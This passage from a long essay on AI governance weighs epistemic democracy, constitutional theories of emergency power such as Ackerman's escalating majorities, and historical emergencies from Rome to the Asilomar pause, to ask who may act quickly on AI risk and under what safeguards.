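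If slowness is partly a choice, a legislature can choose to act faster. Parliaments have passed crisis statutes within weeks, so none of the laws in the table shows how fast a legislature can move. Saward would sometimes deliberately slow the process, with pauses for public comment, pilot projects or referendums in several stages. A temporary measure could apply in the meantime.

The case for such pauses is that a properly debated law is less likely to need repair. California offers some support. SB 53 followed a veto and an expert report and became law within nine months of its introduction, though it may have passed more easily because it was a pared-back version of SB 1047. New York passed its bill in 99 days and then kept amending it until March 2026. But the AI Act was negotiated for nearly three years and still needed a second law to postpone it, because lawmakers had fixed the dates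 before anyone had written the standards.

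## Epistemic democracy: do experts acting alone decide better?

Step 4 of the urgency argument is that the smaller body will choose well enough. If a few experts would choose as well as the public, the model of waiting gives no reason to deliberate first. Epistemic democracy is the view that democratic procedures are worth having partly because they tend to reach good decisions. Its defenders argue that large groups have strengths a few experts lack.

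### The jury theorem

The best-known argument for large groups is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one of the options is correct. Each member has the same probability p of choosing it, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a bigger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. For a group of n members, where n is odd, the chance is

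P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n.

If five experts are each right 70% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. A majority of 101 voters who are each right only 55% of the time will do about as well, and with 1,001 such voters the figure rises to 99.9%. A large group can therefore make up for much of its members' lack of knowledge, provided they are each right more than half the time. If each voter were right 45% of the time, a majority of the 101 would be right only 16% of the time, and a larger group would do even worse.

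Many proposed shortcuts would leave the decision to one president or chief executive. Even if that person is an expert who is right 70% of the time, the chance of a correct decision stays at 70%, because no one else's judgment is combined with theirs.

But adding people to a group of experts doesn't always help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the main threat to the idea that bigger groups decide better is unequal competence. Adding four of the voters who are right 55% of the time to the five experts lowers the majority's accuracy from 84% to 80%, because four are too few to cancel one another's errors. Adding a hundred instead raises it to 88%.

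### Shared mistakes

All these figures assume independent errors. People who vote in secret and never meet can still make the same mistake if they have all read the same misleading report. Suppose that on a share c of questions, everyone in a group relies on one source, which is right with probability p, the same as a single member. On the remaining questions they judge independently, and the group is right with probability P. Its overall probability of being right is then c × p + (1 − c) × P.

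| Share of questions with a common source | Five experts (70% each) | 101 voters (55% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 84% |
| 25% | 80% | 77% |
| 50% | 77% | 70% |
| 75% | 73% | 62% |
| 100% | 70% | 55% |

Correlation hurts the crowd more because nearly all of its accuracy came from its size. If both groups are equally correlated, the experts win. The crowd matches them only if the experts rely on common sources much more than the voters do. For example, experts at 50% and voters at 25% are both right 77% of the time.

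AI experts may make the same mistakes partly because the labs hire from the same pool of people. Many experts also rely on the same forecasts and measurements, such as METR's time horizon. If that measure overstates what AI agents can do in practice, everyone who relies on it will err in the same direction. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes a more general reason, which it calls expert homogeneity. The best strategies for a task tend to be similar, so people selected for ability often search in the same places and get stuck at the same points.

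These are grounds for suspicion, but they aren't enough to determine a value for c. Erdil and Patel differ by years on when AI will overtake human experts, so the experts' errors are far from identical. Voters also share sources, including party leaders and a few large news outlets.

Adding people to a decision can't help much when the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for this, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In a very large group, the majority is right about as often as the evidence points the right way. If in one case out of five the evidence about a model's safety would mislead most people, the majority of a million people would also be wrong in about one case out of five. Better evidence would then help more than additional voters. AI companies hold some of the best evidence about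 AI, as the passages Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment illustrate. Part of the experts' advantage is therefore access to evidence, which a law could extend to other people.

Deliberation gives people more sources in common, which makes their errors more alike, but it usually leaves each of them better informed. If discussion raised the accuracy of each of the 101 voters from 55% to 60%, and their errors stayed independent, the majority would be right 98% of the time, up from 84%. If the discussion also led them all to rely on one source for a quarter of the questions, the majority would still be right 88% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that discussion sometimes spreads bad evidence or starts a cascade of opinion.

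### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) offer a different argument for including many people. Their paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* reports that a team picked at random from a large, varied pool of capable problem solvers can outperform a team of the best individuals, because the best tend to think alike.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the idea with a small example that has four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, in rising order of value. Solver 1 can improve a to b and c to d, solver 2 can only improve b to c, and solver 3 can only improve a to b. Solver 1 is the best on average, but a team of copies of solver 1 that starts at a will stop at b. If solver 2 joins the team, it can improve b to c, and solver 1 can then improve c to d.

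This theorem is central to Landemore's case for "open democracy." If variety in how people think matters more than individual ability, and including many people is the surest way to get variety, then a large assembly chosen by lot should decide better than a small panel of experts.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the theorem has very little content. It assumes that even the best solver sometimes gets stuck, and its other assumptions guarantee that the whole pool working together never does. The proof also needs unlimited copies of each solver. With six solvers in the pool, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six. Someone who makes 10,000 draws and keeps the best fifty will almost certainly end up with fifty copies of the same solver, who together do no better than one. So the theorem compares the whole pool with a single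 member.

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, in which a team of ten randomly chosen solvers beat a team of the ten best out of 6,840. Thompson reproduced that result, then tried teams chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. Those teams did worse than the median random team, so it is doubtful that diversity explains the result.

The theorem assumes that every solver ranks the solutions in the same order. Romaniega lists this assumption first, and it may be the most damaging one for politics, since someone who wants superintelligence soon and someone who wants it banned rank the solutions differently. Romaniega thinks the theorem, properly applied, would support a version of rule by the able, though that result also depends on the starting assumptions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes more cautiously that diversity may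 sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

Research on actual tasks is a better guide. According to the review of earlier work in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity has mattered more when people estimate a quantity, and ability more on hard technical or mathematical problems. If this carries over to AI, a diverse group should be good at estimating when a capability will arrive, while specialists should be better at testing whether anyone can break a lab's safeguards.

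### Knowledge and authority

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks defenders of democracy are too generous to voters. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan argues that most people know little about politics because a single vote almost never changes a result, and that many of the better informed support their party the way fans support a team. Brennan compares people living under an ignorant majority's laws to a defendant convicted by a jury that ignored the evidence or acted out of spite. Both have a fair complaint, Brennan argues, because everyone is entitled to have power over them used competently and in good faith. Brennan therefore takes seriously forms of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, such as extra votes for people who pass a test or an expert council that can veto laws.

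Brennan's argument extends easily to AI, since few voters could say what pretraining loss measures. But its demand for competence and good faith applies to experts too, and a company chief whose fortune depends on the decision would have trouble meeting it. Voter examinations and expert councils would also take years to design and enact. Brennan proposes them as reforms to the ordinary process, and he doesn't identify anyone who may set that process aside in the meantime.

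David Estlund grants in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know better than others what a society should do, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund asks. A doctor may know what a patient ought to eat without being entitled to give orders about it. Estlund holds that power over other people needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who knows better.

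Whoever picks the experts has already made much of the decision. On AI, for example, Yudkowsky, Altman, Sacks and Narayanan all have admirers who consider them experts, and they would do very different things with the power to decide.

Estlund's theory leaves an opening for emergencies. In one example, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a crash. The passenger never agreed to take orders, but refusing would be wrong, and Estlund thinks this is enough to give the attendant authority. Someone who wants a president or an AI lab to act alone could claim that the president or lab is in the attendant's position. But everyone on the plane can see the wreckage and knows roughly what helping involves, whereas people disagree about both the danger from AI and the remedy.

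### Correcting mistakes

Elizabeth Anderson's essay "The Epistemology of Democracy" (2006) shifts attention from voting to what happens afterwards. Following John Dewey, Anderson treats a law as an experiment. The people it affects find out how well it works and report back through elections, protests and the press, and the legislature revises it, so dissent is useful after a decision as well as before. In one of Anderson's examples, men in forestry groups in India and Nepal made rules for the forests with little input from the women who gathered firewood there. The rules worked badly, partly because women who needed fuel broke them. The men may have been capable, but they lacked information that the women had.

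Innerarity (2023) argues in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take over* that democracies keep their balance by exposing expert knowledge to public criticism. A secret crash programme would do badly by this standard because most people who might notice its mistakes wouldn't know it existed.

The account is weakest where the harm is irreversible, because no one could learn from an experiment that killed everyone. In such cases, feedback has to come from smaller failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and from objections raised before the decision. Irreversibility is therefore also a reason to hear critics before acting, at least when the proposed measure is itself hard to undo.

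Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) uses the word "shortcut" more broadly, for any arrangement that expects citizens to defer blindly to other people's decisions. This includes handing power to experts, but also holding a citizens' assembly whose decisions bind everyone else. The assembly's members resemble the wider public at first, but many change their minds after hearing evidence that the public hasn't heard. Outsiders have no more control over the assembly than over a panel of experts. Lafont would rather have assemblies inform public debate and challenge officials than decide in the public's place.

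A supporter of assemblies, such as Landemore, could answer that citizens already defer to elected legislators, usually without following the debates. That is true, but citizens can vote legislators out. If anyone can join, the fast online consultation Landemore proposed for AI is less open to Lafont's objection than a small binding assembly would be.

Lafont also argues, on practical grounds, that a government can't get far by ignoring citizens' opinions, because citizens have to live with its decisions and help carry them out. This is a strong objection to imposing a permanent ban or a long pause from above, since either would need public support for years. It is a much weaker objection to ordering a halt to one training run, which only one company has to obey for a few weeks.

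### The dispute over democratising AI

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that it would be dangerous to rely on researchers who study threats to humanity's survival, an obvious choice for the small body in the urgency argument. They say much of the field takes a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three uncommon beliefs. Transhumanism values transforming people into more capable beings. Total utilitarianism aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, counting everyone who might ever live. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations the best choice is the one with the best effects on the far future.

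These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Under Bostrom's early definition of existential risk, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major technological progress. Most people would probably be surprised to hear this called a catastrophe. An official with emergency authority to prevent existential catastrophe under this definition could use that authority to stop people from choosing a slower future.

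Cremer and Kemp also describe a common form of the urgency argument, in which the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what it wants. They reply that nobody can list the threats to humanity's potential without first deciding which futures are worth having. This is convincing for threats to potential, but they accept that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction. Their objection therefore does little to weaken the narrower argument about AI that might kill everyone.

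Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for democratic control: the future is a shared project, diverse groups judge better, and voters will restrain extreme measures because they could be among the victims. The claim about better judgement relies on Hong and Page's theorem and on Landemore, so Thompson's criticism weakens it. The other two reasons don't need the theorem. But restraint can also have drawbacks. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, and the same caution might delay a useful AI system.

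In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) argues for making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, although the title seems to suggest the opposite view. Himmelreich proposes this as an alternative to having more people take part directly in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Himmelreich objects that such participation would use a lot of resources, duplicate existing institutions and overlook moral problems, and that it isn't the right response to the injustices that prompt the demand for it.

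None of this supports bypassing those institutions, because participation is redundant only if legislatures and agencies are already doing their work. Himmelreich disagrees with Cremer and Kemp mainly about who should check the experts. Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies and a wider pool of citizens to approve policies, while Himmelreich puts more weight on accountable administration. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) treats eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but allows that democratisation may have drawbacks.

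Some of the dispute is about what "democratising AI" means. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider sharing of its profits, and democratic control over its governance. Democratic control takes precedence because the public might decide to restrict the other three. Zuckerberg's plan to give powerful AI to as many people as possible would democratise its use, but a company would still decide whether that was safe.

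### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Experts have the clearest advantage on technical questions, such as whether a model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Suppose they estimate that a training run has a probability p of causing a disaster. Going ahead is worthwhile, on the simplest calculation, if

B > p × H

where B is the value of the benefit and H the badness of the harm. If p is 1%, somebody should accept the risk only if the benefit is worth more than a hundredth of the harm. Safety researchers may know more about p than anyone else, but they have no special knowledge of how to weigh faster medical progress against other people's lives. The formula also leaves out who gets the benefit and who bears the risk. A shareholder in the lab and a farmer in another country could agree on p and reasonably disagree about the training run.

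The jury theorem applies more easily to the estimate than to the choice, because it requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Critics doubt that political and moral questions have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the real problem is often that the question is ambiguous, for example about whether voters should judge what best promotes the public good or what best satisfies citizens' preferences. "Should the lab proceed?" is ambiguous in this way.

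People often settle questions of value as if they were technical ones. The EU's AI Act requires companies to reduce the remaining risk of a high-risk system to an acceptable level, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. *From technology to democracy* concludes that such standards, along with voluntary codes and supervised test schemes, favour flexibility, technical expertise and market integration over public contestation. Publix similarly criticises companies for presenting their own decisions as purely technical.

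But the public still needs the estimates of risk. Two people with the same values will probably disagree about the training run if one puts the chance of disaster at 0.01% and the other puts it at 20%. Voters are mostly guessing if they decide how much risk to accept without knowing roughly how much there is.

A legislature can decide in advance how much risk to accept and delegate to expert evaluators the authority to judge whether a particular model exceeds that level. This keeps experts on the questions they are best placed to answer, but it works only for dangers that legislators foresaw clearly enough to specify.

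## Constitutional theory: when emergency power is legitimate

Many constitutions provide emergency powers for dangers that legislators couldn't specify in advance. Lawyers and political theorists have argued for a century about whether a democracy may suspend its normal procedures to save itself. They mostly had wars, uprisings and terrorism in mind, but their dispute also bears on step 6 of the urgency argument, the claim that the smaller body may act alone.

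### Who decides that the rules no longer apply

"Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," the German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote in 1922. The idea is that no constitution can list every situation in which following its rules would be fatal, so somebody must decide when to set them aside, and that person holds the highest power whatever the constitution provides. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion is too strong, because people who can't foresee a danger can still settle in advance who declares an emergency, what it permits and when it lapses. Schmitt later joined the Nazi party, and Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, calls his use of the idea "a battering ram against liberal democracy".

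Schmitt (1926), in *Dictatorship*, gave a narrower account, in which a dictatorship suspends certain legal barriers to restore or bring about a normal state of affairs. Behrends (2017), in *Dictatorship*, quotes a similar line, that a dictatorship which doesn't aim to make itself redundant is despotism. Schmitt's words "or bring about" weaken this limit a good deal. A ruler restoring the old order has finished when it returns, but one building a new order, such as a society safe for superintelligence, can always claim to need more time.

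The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter wanted emergency rule to stay within the constitution. According to Ogden's (1949) summary in *Book Reviews and Notices*, he assumed that democracies design their complex machinery for peaceful conditions and that it often can't cope with a great crisis. In *Constitutional Dictatorship*, Rossiter concluded that no government can survive if it rules out dictatorship when the nation's life is at stake. He attached eleven conditions, including that the emergency regime be indispensable and that the people who will hold its powers not decide when it begins or ends. The conditions also require the regime to provide for its own end from the outset, change no more than the crisis requires, and make none of its measures permanent.

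In *Constitutional Dictatorship*, Levinson and Balkin define the term as a system that lets some person or institution make binding rules and apply them "unhindered by timely legal checks". Their definition does not mention a crisis, and they find elements of such a system in the modern American presidency. Under this definition, the power can be confined to one subject. For example, an official who could halt any training run by order, and whom no court could overrule for six months, would be a constitutional dictator over AI training.

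### Trusting the executive, or letting it break the law

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think judges should nearly always defer to the government in an emergency. Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) lays out the reasoning. Once a government has used up the policies that improve both security and liberty, more of one means less of the other. An emergency changes this tradeoff, and a well-functioning government tightens security when the danger rises and relaxes it when the danger falls. Judges have no reason to think they would balance the two better, so their review can't improve the result. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule add that deference lets the executive act quickly, and that rights violations that would be intolerable in normal times become tolerable when the stakes are higher.

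Critics had objected that executives panic, that elected majorities make minorities bear the burden, and that each emergency permanently expands executive power. The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, a hostile review, grants that Posner and Vermeule answer all three objections cogently. The larger difficulty is that they assume a government that makes no systematic errors, cares about everyone's welfare, and is as willing to give powers back as it was to take them. Their argument also compares the government with judges, so it gives a president no reason to act without the legislature. Vermeule (2008) notes that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but that the political opposition and other groups can limit how much.

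Whether courts defer to the executive in an emergency seems to depend on the kind of case. American judges gave the executive wide latitude in the first years of the conflict with al Qaeda. But *Regulatory Pluralism Empirical Analysis* (2023), which examined agencies' decisions during national emergencies, found no evidence that courts defer substantially. Litigants chose the courts most likely to favour them. An AI company fighting a shutdown order would have much more in common with those litigants than with a detainee, and could afford to do the same.

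Oren Gross proposes something that sounds more reckless and may be more honest. If an official thinks the law stands in the way of preventing a disaster, the official should break it openly and then ask the public to ratify what happened. Gross, in *Chaos and Rules*, argues that this keeps the ordinary rules intact, since nobody has to stretch them to fit, and that uncertainty about ratification makes officials think twice. If r is the chance of ratification and L the penalty without it, the official expects to pay

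(1 − r) × L

An official who is 90% sure of forgiveness expects a tenth of the penalty, and one who is 50% sure expects half of it, so the expected penalty is five times as large in the weaker case.

Ackerman replies that lawlessness may escalate once officials treat it as a virtue, because a frightened public is easily frightened further. AI raises a more specific problem, which is that the penalty only deters people who can still be punished. A lab that had used a superintelligence to disable its rivals, or an official in command of one, might face no real penalty, in which case L would be close to zero. A secret crash programme fails for a different reason, because the public can't ratify what it hasn't heard about.

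### Thinking beforehand

The Harvard literary scholar Elaine Scarry rejects the claim that emergencies leave no time to think. In an interview excerpted in The Rumpus' *Emergency Thinking* (2011), she discusses her book *Thinking in an Emergency* and says that governments often make this claim spuriously. "Thinking and emergency action are deeply compatible," she says, because people can deliberate beforehand and build the results into protocols, procedures and laws. Someone who gives first aid after a heart attack doesn't debate how hard to press on the chest, because other people settled that years ago and the rescuer has practised it. Honig places Scarry among the writers who think deliberation works perfectly well even when a situation seems to call for a single decider.

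For AI, this would mean rehearsing a shutdown, including who may order it, how the lab checks that the order is genuine, and which machines go off in what sequence. Drills would save time that a decree can't, because they speed up carrying out a decision as well as reaching one. They would help less in an emergency that nobody had rehearsed.

Ready-made emergency machinery may also tempt officials to use it. Ackerman raises this objection to his own proposal: "If you build it, they will come", and middling crises will start to count as emergencies. He answers that relying on judges to permit too much during a crisis and regret it over the following decades worked tolerably when crises came once or twice in a lifetime, but won't if they come often. Tribe and Gudridge open their reply to him, *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), by warning against talk of leaving the Constitution behind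 in times of grave peril.

### Ackerman's escalating majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, was writing after the attacks of September 2001, and the power he had in mind was the detention of suspects without the usual evidence. He wanted a government to be able to reassure a frightened public for a few months without damaging liberty for good. Under his scheme the executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, and for two at most if it isn't. After that the emergency ends unless the legislature renews it, and each renewal takes a larger share of the votes. In a legislature of 100 members, with the shorter of the intervals he suggests, it would work like this:

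| Period | Votes needed to continue | Votes enough to end it |
|---|---|---|
| First week | None (executive alone) | – |
| Next two months | 51 | 50 |
| Two months after that | 60 | 41 |
| Two months after that | 70 | 31 |
| Every further two months | 80 | 21 |

If an emergency lapses, the share needed to declare a new one comes down again on the same timetable.

The rising threshold is meant to change how politicians behave well before it blocks an extension. A president who will need opposition votes in two months has a reason to use the powers with restraint. The governing party can't easily campaign as the nation's saviour when the state of emergency depends on its rivals' consent. Legislators who dislike emergency powers can vote for them while the public is terrified, and later oppose another extension on the grounds that they have already supported the powers twice.

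Ackerman points to a civil liberties scorecard for the 2001–2002 Congress as evidence that enough members might defect. On it, 115 House members voted the libertarian way on 80% of the issues, more than the 88 needed to end an emergency at the 80% stage. But the same Congress passed the Patriot Act by overwhelming margins, and a scorecard of fifteen assorted votes is weak evidence of what members would do a few months after an attack.

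South Africa has adopted a simpler version. Parliament can approve an emergency by a simple majority for up to 21 days and extend it once, by the same majority, for up to three months. Every later extension requires a 60% vote. When Ackerman wrote, one party held 266 of the 400 seats, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. Poland allows an emergency to last 90 days, with a single extension of 60 days. Ackerman thinks this is too rigid, because officials will be tempted to ignore a law that declares the danger over while it continues.

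Under this scheme, renewing an emergency gets harder every two months, but passing an ordinary statute doesn't. Suppose a legislature introduced a permanent AI law on the day of the declaration and moved as fast as New York's did with the RAISE Act. It would pass the bill on day 99, while 60% was still enough to renew the emergency. If another 190 days passed before the governor signed it, as happened in New York, the legislature would have to renew the emergency twice with 80% votes to keep it in force until then. Anyone who wanted the protection to last would have a strong reason to get the ordinary law enacted quickly.

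### When the danger is a forecast

Ackerman insists that only an actual attack may trigger a state of emergency. He argues that a "clear and present danger" isn't enough, because security services always describe the threats they see as serious and classify the evidence as top secret. Under that standard, a politician could find grounds for an emergency on almost any day, but nobody can fake the destruction caused by an attack.

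A simple calculation supports him. Suppose danger is present in one month out of fifty, and officials raise an alarm in 90% of those months but also in 10% of the months without danger. Only about 16% of the alarms would be genuine. Better tests of AI models would raise that share, but while danger is rare, even a fairly accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms.

Yet waiting for a disaster before acting doesn't help if the first one is irreversible. Ackerman knew that his design didn't cover this case. He thought terrorists could kill huge numbers of people without bringing down an American government, and he allowed that unlimited emergency power might be a plausible response to a threat that could destroy the state. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction could therefore argue that his limits don't apply, but his reason for them still seems to hold. He wanted a visible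 trigger because politicians manipulate invisible ones, and they can do that just as easily when the alleged danger is extinction. A reasonable compromise is to use an earlier trigger that outsiders can check, such as AI agents breaking into a real company's systems, or a model failing a test for dangerous capabilities that an independent evaluator has repeated. Because false alarms are so common, the first response should also be one that officials can reverse.

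The lack of an end date is as much a problem as the lack of an attack. Wars end with a surrender or a treaty, but Ackerman pointed out that a war on terrorism never does, and people won't unlearn how to build a dangerous model either. *Crisis Government* warns that prolonged emergency arrangements can become tools for destroying the order they were meant to protect, as Germany's did in the 1930s. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal handles this better than testing whether the danger has passed, because nobody has to prove that it has. The drawback is that 21 members out of 100 could end a halt that was still needed, and a wealthy industry could focus its lobbying on them.

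Ackerman expected the executive to hide embarrassing facts, so he would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates for the chair, and the governing party would choose the one it objected to least. The committees would see every government document immediately and report to the legislature before each vote, in secret if necessary. With AI, companies rather than the government hold much of the important evidence, such as the passages Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, so the committees would also need a right to see company records.

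Outsiders also can't correct for an AI company's self-interest as they would for a security service's, which nearly always leads it to overstate threats. An AI company may exaggerate a danger to burden its rivals or play it down to keep selling a product, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing. This weakens the case for deference too. Posner and Vermeule ask judges to trust an executive that knows more than they do, but if the executive depends on the companies for its facts, the judges would in effect be trusting the companies.

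### A checklist

Although these theories differ, they suggest seven safeguards for any power to act quickly on AI. A two-week halt to one training run may not need all of them. An irreversible measure needs stronger checks before it starts, because expiry and later review come too late.

1. *Defined trigger.* The law names an event that people outside the government and the company can verify. Ackerman would leave some room for judgement about its scale rather than fix a number of deaths.
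2. *Separate declarer and user.* Whoever declares the emergency doesn't get the powers, a rule that goes back to the Roman Republic. A lab may raise the alarm, but it shouldn't run the project that follows or choose which of its competitors must stop.
3. *Narrow scope.* The law lists what officials may do, such as halting a run or disconnecting machines. It rules out censorship and any change to the basic laws on the legislature, executive and courts. Ackerman doubts that wording alone will restrain a president in a panic, so this depends on the other safeguards.
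4. *Expiry.* The power lapses within days unless the legislature votes for it, and renewal gets harder each time.
5. *Court review.* Ackerman wouldn't have judges second-guess the declaration in the first days, but they would enforce the vote count, which is easy to check. Detainees would hear the grounds for their detention at once, and the government would have to produce hard evidence within 45 to 60 days. A company under a shutdown order could have the same two stages, probably with a shorter wait.
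6. *Public record.* Officials write down their reasons and evidence when they act. An opposition-led committee decides how much must stay secret, and for how long.
7. *Later accounting.* An inquest with an opposition chair and majority publishes a report within a year. Ackerman would also compensate innocent detainees from the security services' own budgets, to discourage careless arrests. Copying this for AI companies would be risky, since an agency that might owe a lab billions for a mistaken halt could hesitate to order a necessary one.

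## Historical cases of government by emergency

Most of these safeguards respond to past failures. The seven cases below, from the Roman dictatorship to the 2008 bank rescue, show how well such limits have worked. Each account covers how fast the decision was, who had no part in it, whether the measure worked, whether the power ended, and who gained.

Famous cases are a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember emergencies that ended in tyranny than ones that ended on schedule. Suppose 10 emergencies in 100 lead to lasting abuse, and historians write about 90% of those but only 5% of the rest. Readers would find nine abuses and four or five harmless emergencies, so abuse would seem like the usual result even though it happens one time in ten. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened if the government had waited. Seven cases can show how a particular limit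 fails, or that a legislature can act within two weeks, but not how often emergency power goes wrong.

| Case | From alarm or proposal to decision | Mainly left out | End of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | Often days | Popular assemblies | Within six months until 202 BC; Caesar's was for life |
| Weimar's Article 48 | One day after the Reichstag fire | Parliament | 1945 |
| Manhattan Project | Secret decision, then 45 months to a tested bomb | Congress and the public | Army control ended with 1946 |
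| Biologists' pause on recombinant DNA | 13 months | Everyone outside the field | After seven months |
| Cambridge's review of the same research | One month to a halt, eight to a law | Research biologists, from the board | Halt ended in February 1977 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 45 days | The public, and most of Congress | Most of the expiring sections became permanent |
| 2008 bank rescue | 13 days | The public | October 2010 |

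### Rome and Weimar

A Roman dictator was an official with no equal colleague who could block him. One of the two consuls, the chief magistrates, named him, usually at the Senate's request. He served until he had finished his task, for six months at most. In Livy's partly legendary account, Cincinnatus defeated the enemy in 458 BC and resigned on his sixteenth day in office. Many later dictators had routine jobs, such as holding elections while the consuls were away at war. Only members of the old aristocracy held the office until the first plebeian dictator in 356 BC, but for about three centuries dictators gave the power back. The last of these dictators served in 202 BC.

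Sulla revived the title in 82 BC after taking Rome with his army. A new law made him dictator with no time limit, to write laws and put the state in order, an open-ended purpose of the kind Schmitt's definition would later allow. Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and his supporters bought up the victims' property. He eventually resigned. Caesar took the dictatorship for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC, shortly before his assassination. The six-month limit had worked while the Senate and consuls could enforce it, but they couldn't do so against a man whose soldiers were loyal to him personally.

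Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president suspend seven basic rights and take other measures needed to restore public order. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, could cancel any of these measures by majority vote. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than a hundred times, including against attempted coups and during the hyperinflation of 1923, and the republic survived.

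In July 1930, the Reichstag tried and failed to stop the German government from ruling by emergency decree. It had rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget measures, and President Paul von Hindenburg had imposed them by decree. On 18 July, 236 members, a narrow majority of those voting, demanded their repeal. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag that day and soon issued a new decree. In the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107, and the Social Democrats then tolerated Brüning's decrees partly because they feared another election. Between 1930 and 1932, the number of laws the Reichstag passed each year fell from 98 to five, while the number of emergency decrees rose from five to 66. The decrees kept the government running, but unemployment passed six million in early 1932.

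The day after the Reichstag building burned in February 1933, Hindenburg signed a decree for Hitler's new government that suspended civil liberties "until further notice". It stayed in force until 1945. The Enabling Act that March, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, was due to expire after four years. The Reichstag passed it by 444 votes to 94, with the Communist members under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers in the building. When it came up for renewal in 1937, the only members left were ones who would vote for it. Ackerman's rising majorities would not have helped, since they depend on an opposition free to vote no. A law on AI emergencies would therefore also have to prevent the executive from dissolving or suspending the legislature while the emergency lasts.

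### The atomic bomb and the bill that followed

On 9 October 1941, Franklin Roosevelt met with his vice-president and his chief science adviser and approved a full effort to find out whether an atomic bomb was possible. The Army tested a bomb on 16 July 1945. Because the work took almost four years, a few more weeks of deliberation at the start would have mattered little. The government kept Congress out to protect the project's secrecy rather than to save time. A handful of congressional leaders learned of the project in 1944, when the Army needed their help to get funding approved without questions. Harry Truman, who as a senator had agreed not to investigate it, got a full briefing only after he became president. The Soviet Union knew more about the project than Congress did because it had informants at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

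The Manhattan Project succeeded technically, but its original reason disappeared before the bomb was finished. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else carried on. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on published terms, but the petition never reached Truman. Present-day proposals for an AI crash programme, such as the one Aschenbrenner predicted, would need a way to stop if the rival turned out to be far behind.

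After the war, the War Department tried to settle the future of atomic energy quickly. Its May–Johnson bill, introduced on 3 October 1945, would have allowed serving officers to run the new agency and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. The House Military Affairs Committee planned a single day of hearings. Manhattan Project scientists, who had accepted military secrecy during the war, went to Washington to lobby against the bill. Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December. The Senate passed it on 1 June 1946 without a recorded vote, the House passed an amended version on 20 July by 265 to 79, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. On 1 January 1947 five civilian commissioners took over from the Army.

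The ten months of debate between the first bill and the signing of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 led to civilian control of the bomb. The delay did little harm because the Army could look after the factories in the meantime. Most decisions remained secret under civilian control. The Act made information about atomic weapons secret by default, and the new commission kept building the weapons.

### The biologists' pause

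Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). By June 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to join DNA, and colleagues at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

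Berg chose six other scientists, who met with him for a day in April 1974. That July they asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, those that might spread antibiotic resistance or toxins to new bacteria and those involving genes from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce the request, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed. The request came 13 months after the conference vote, which isn't especially fast, given that New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in just over three months.

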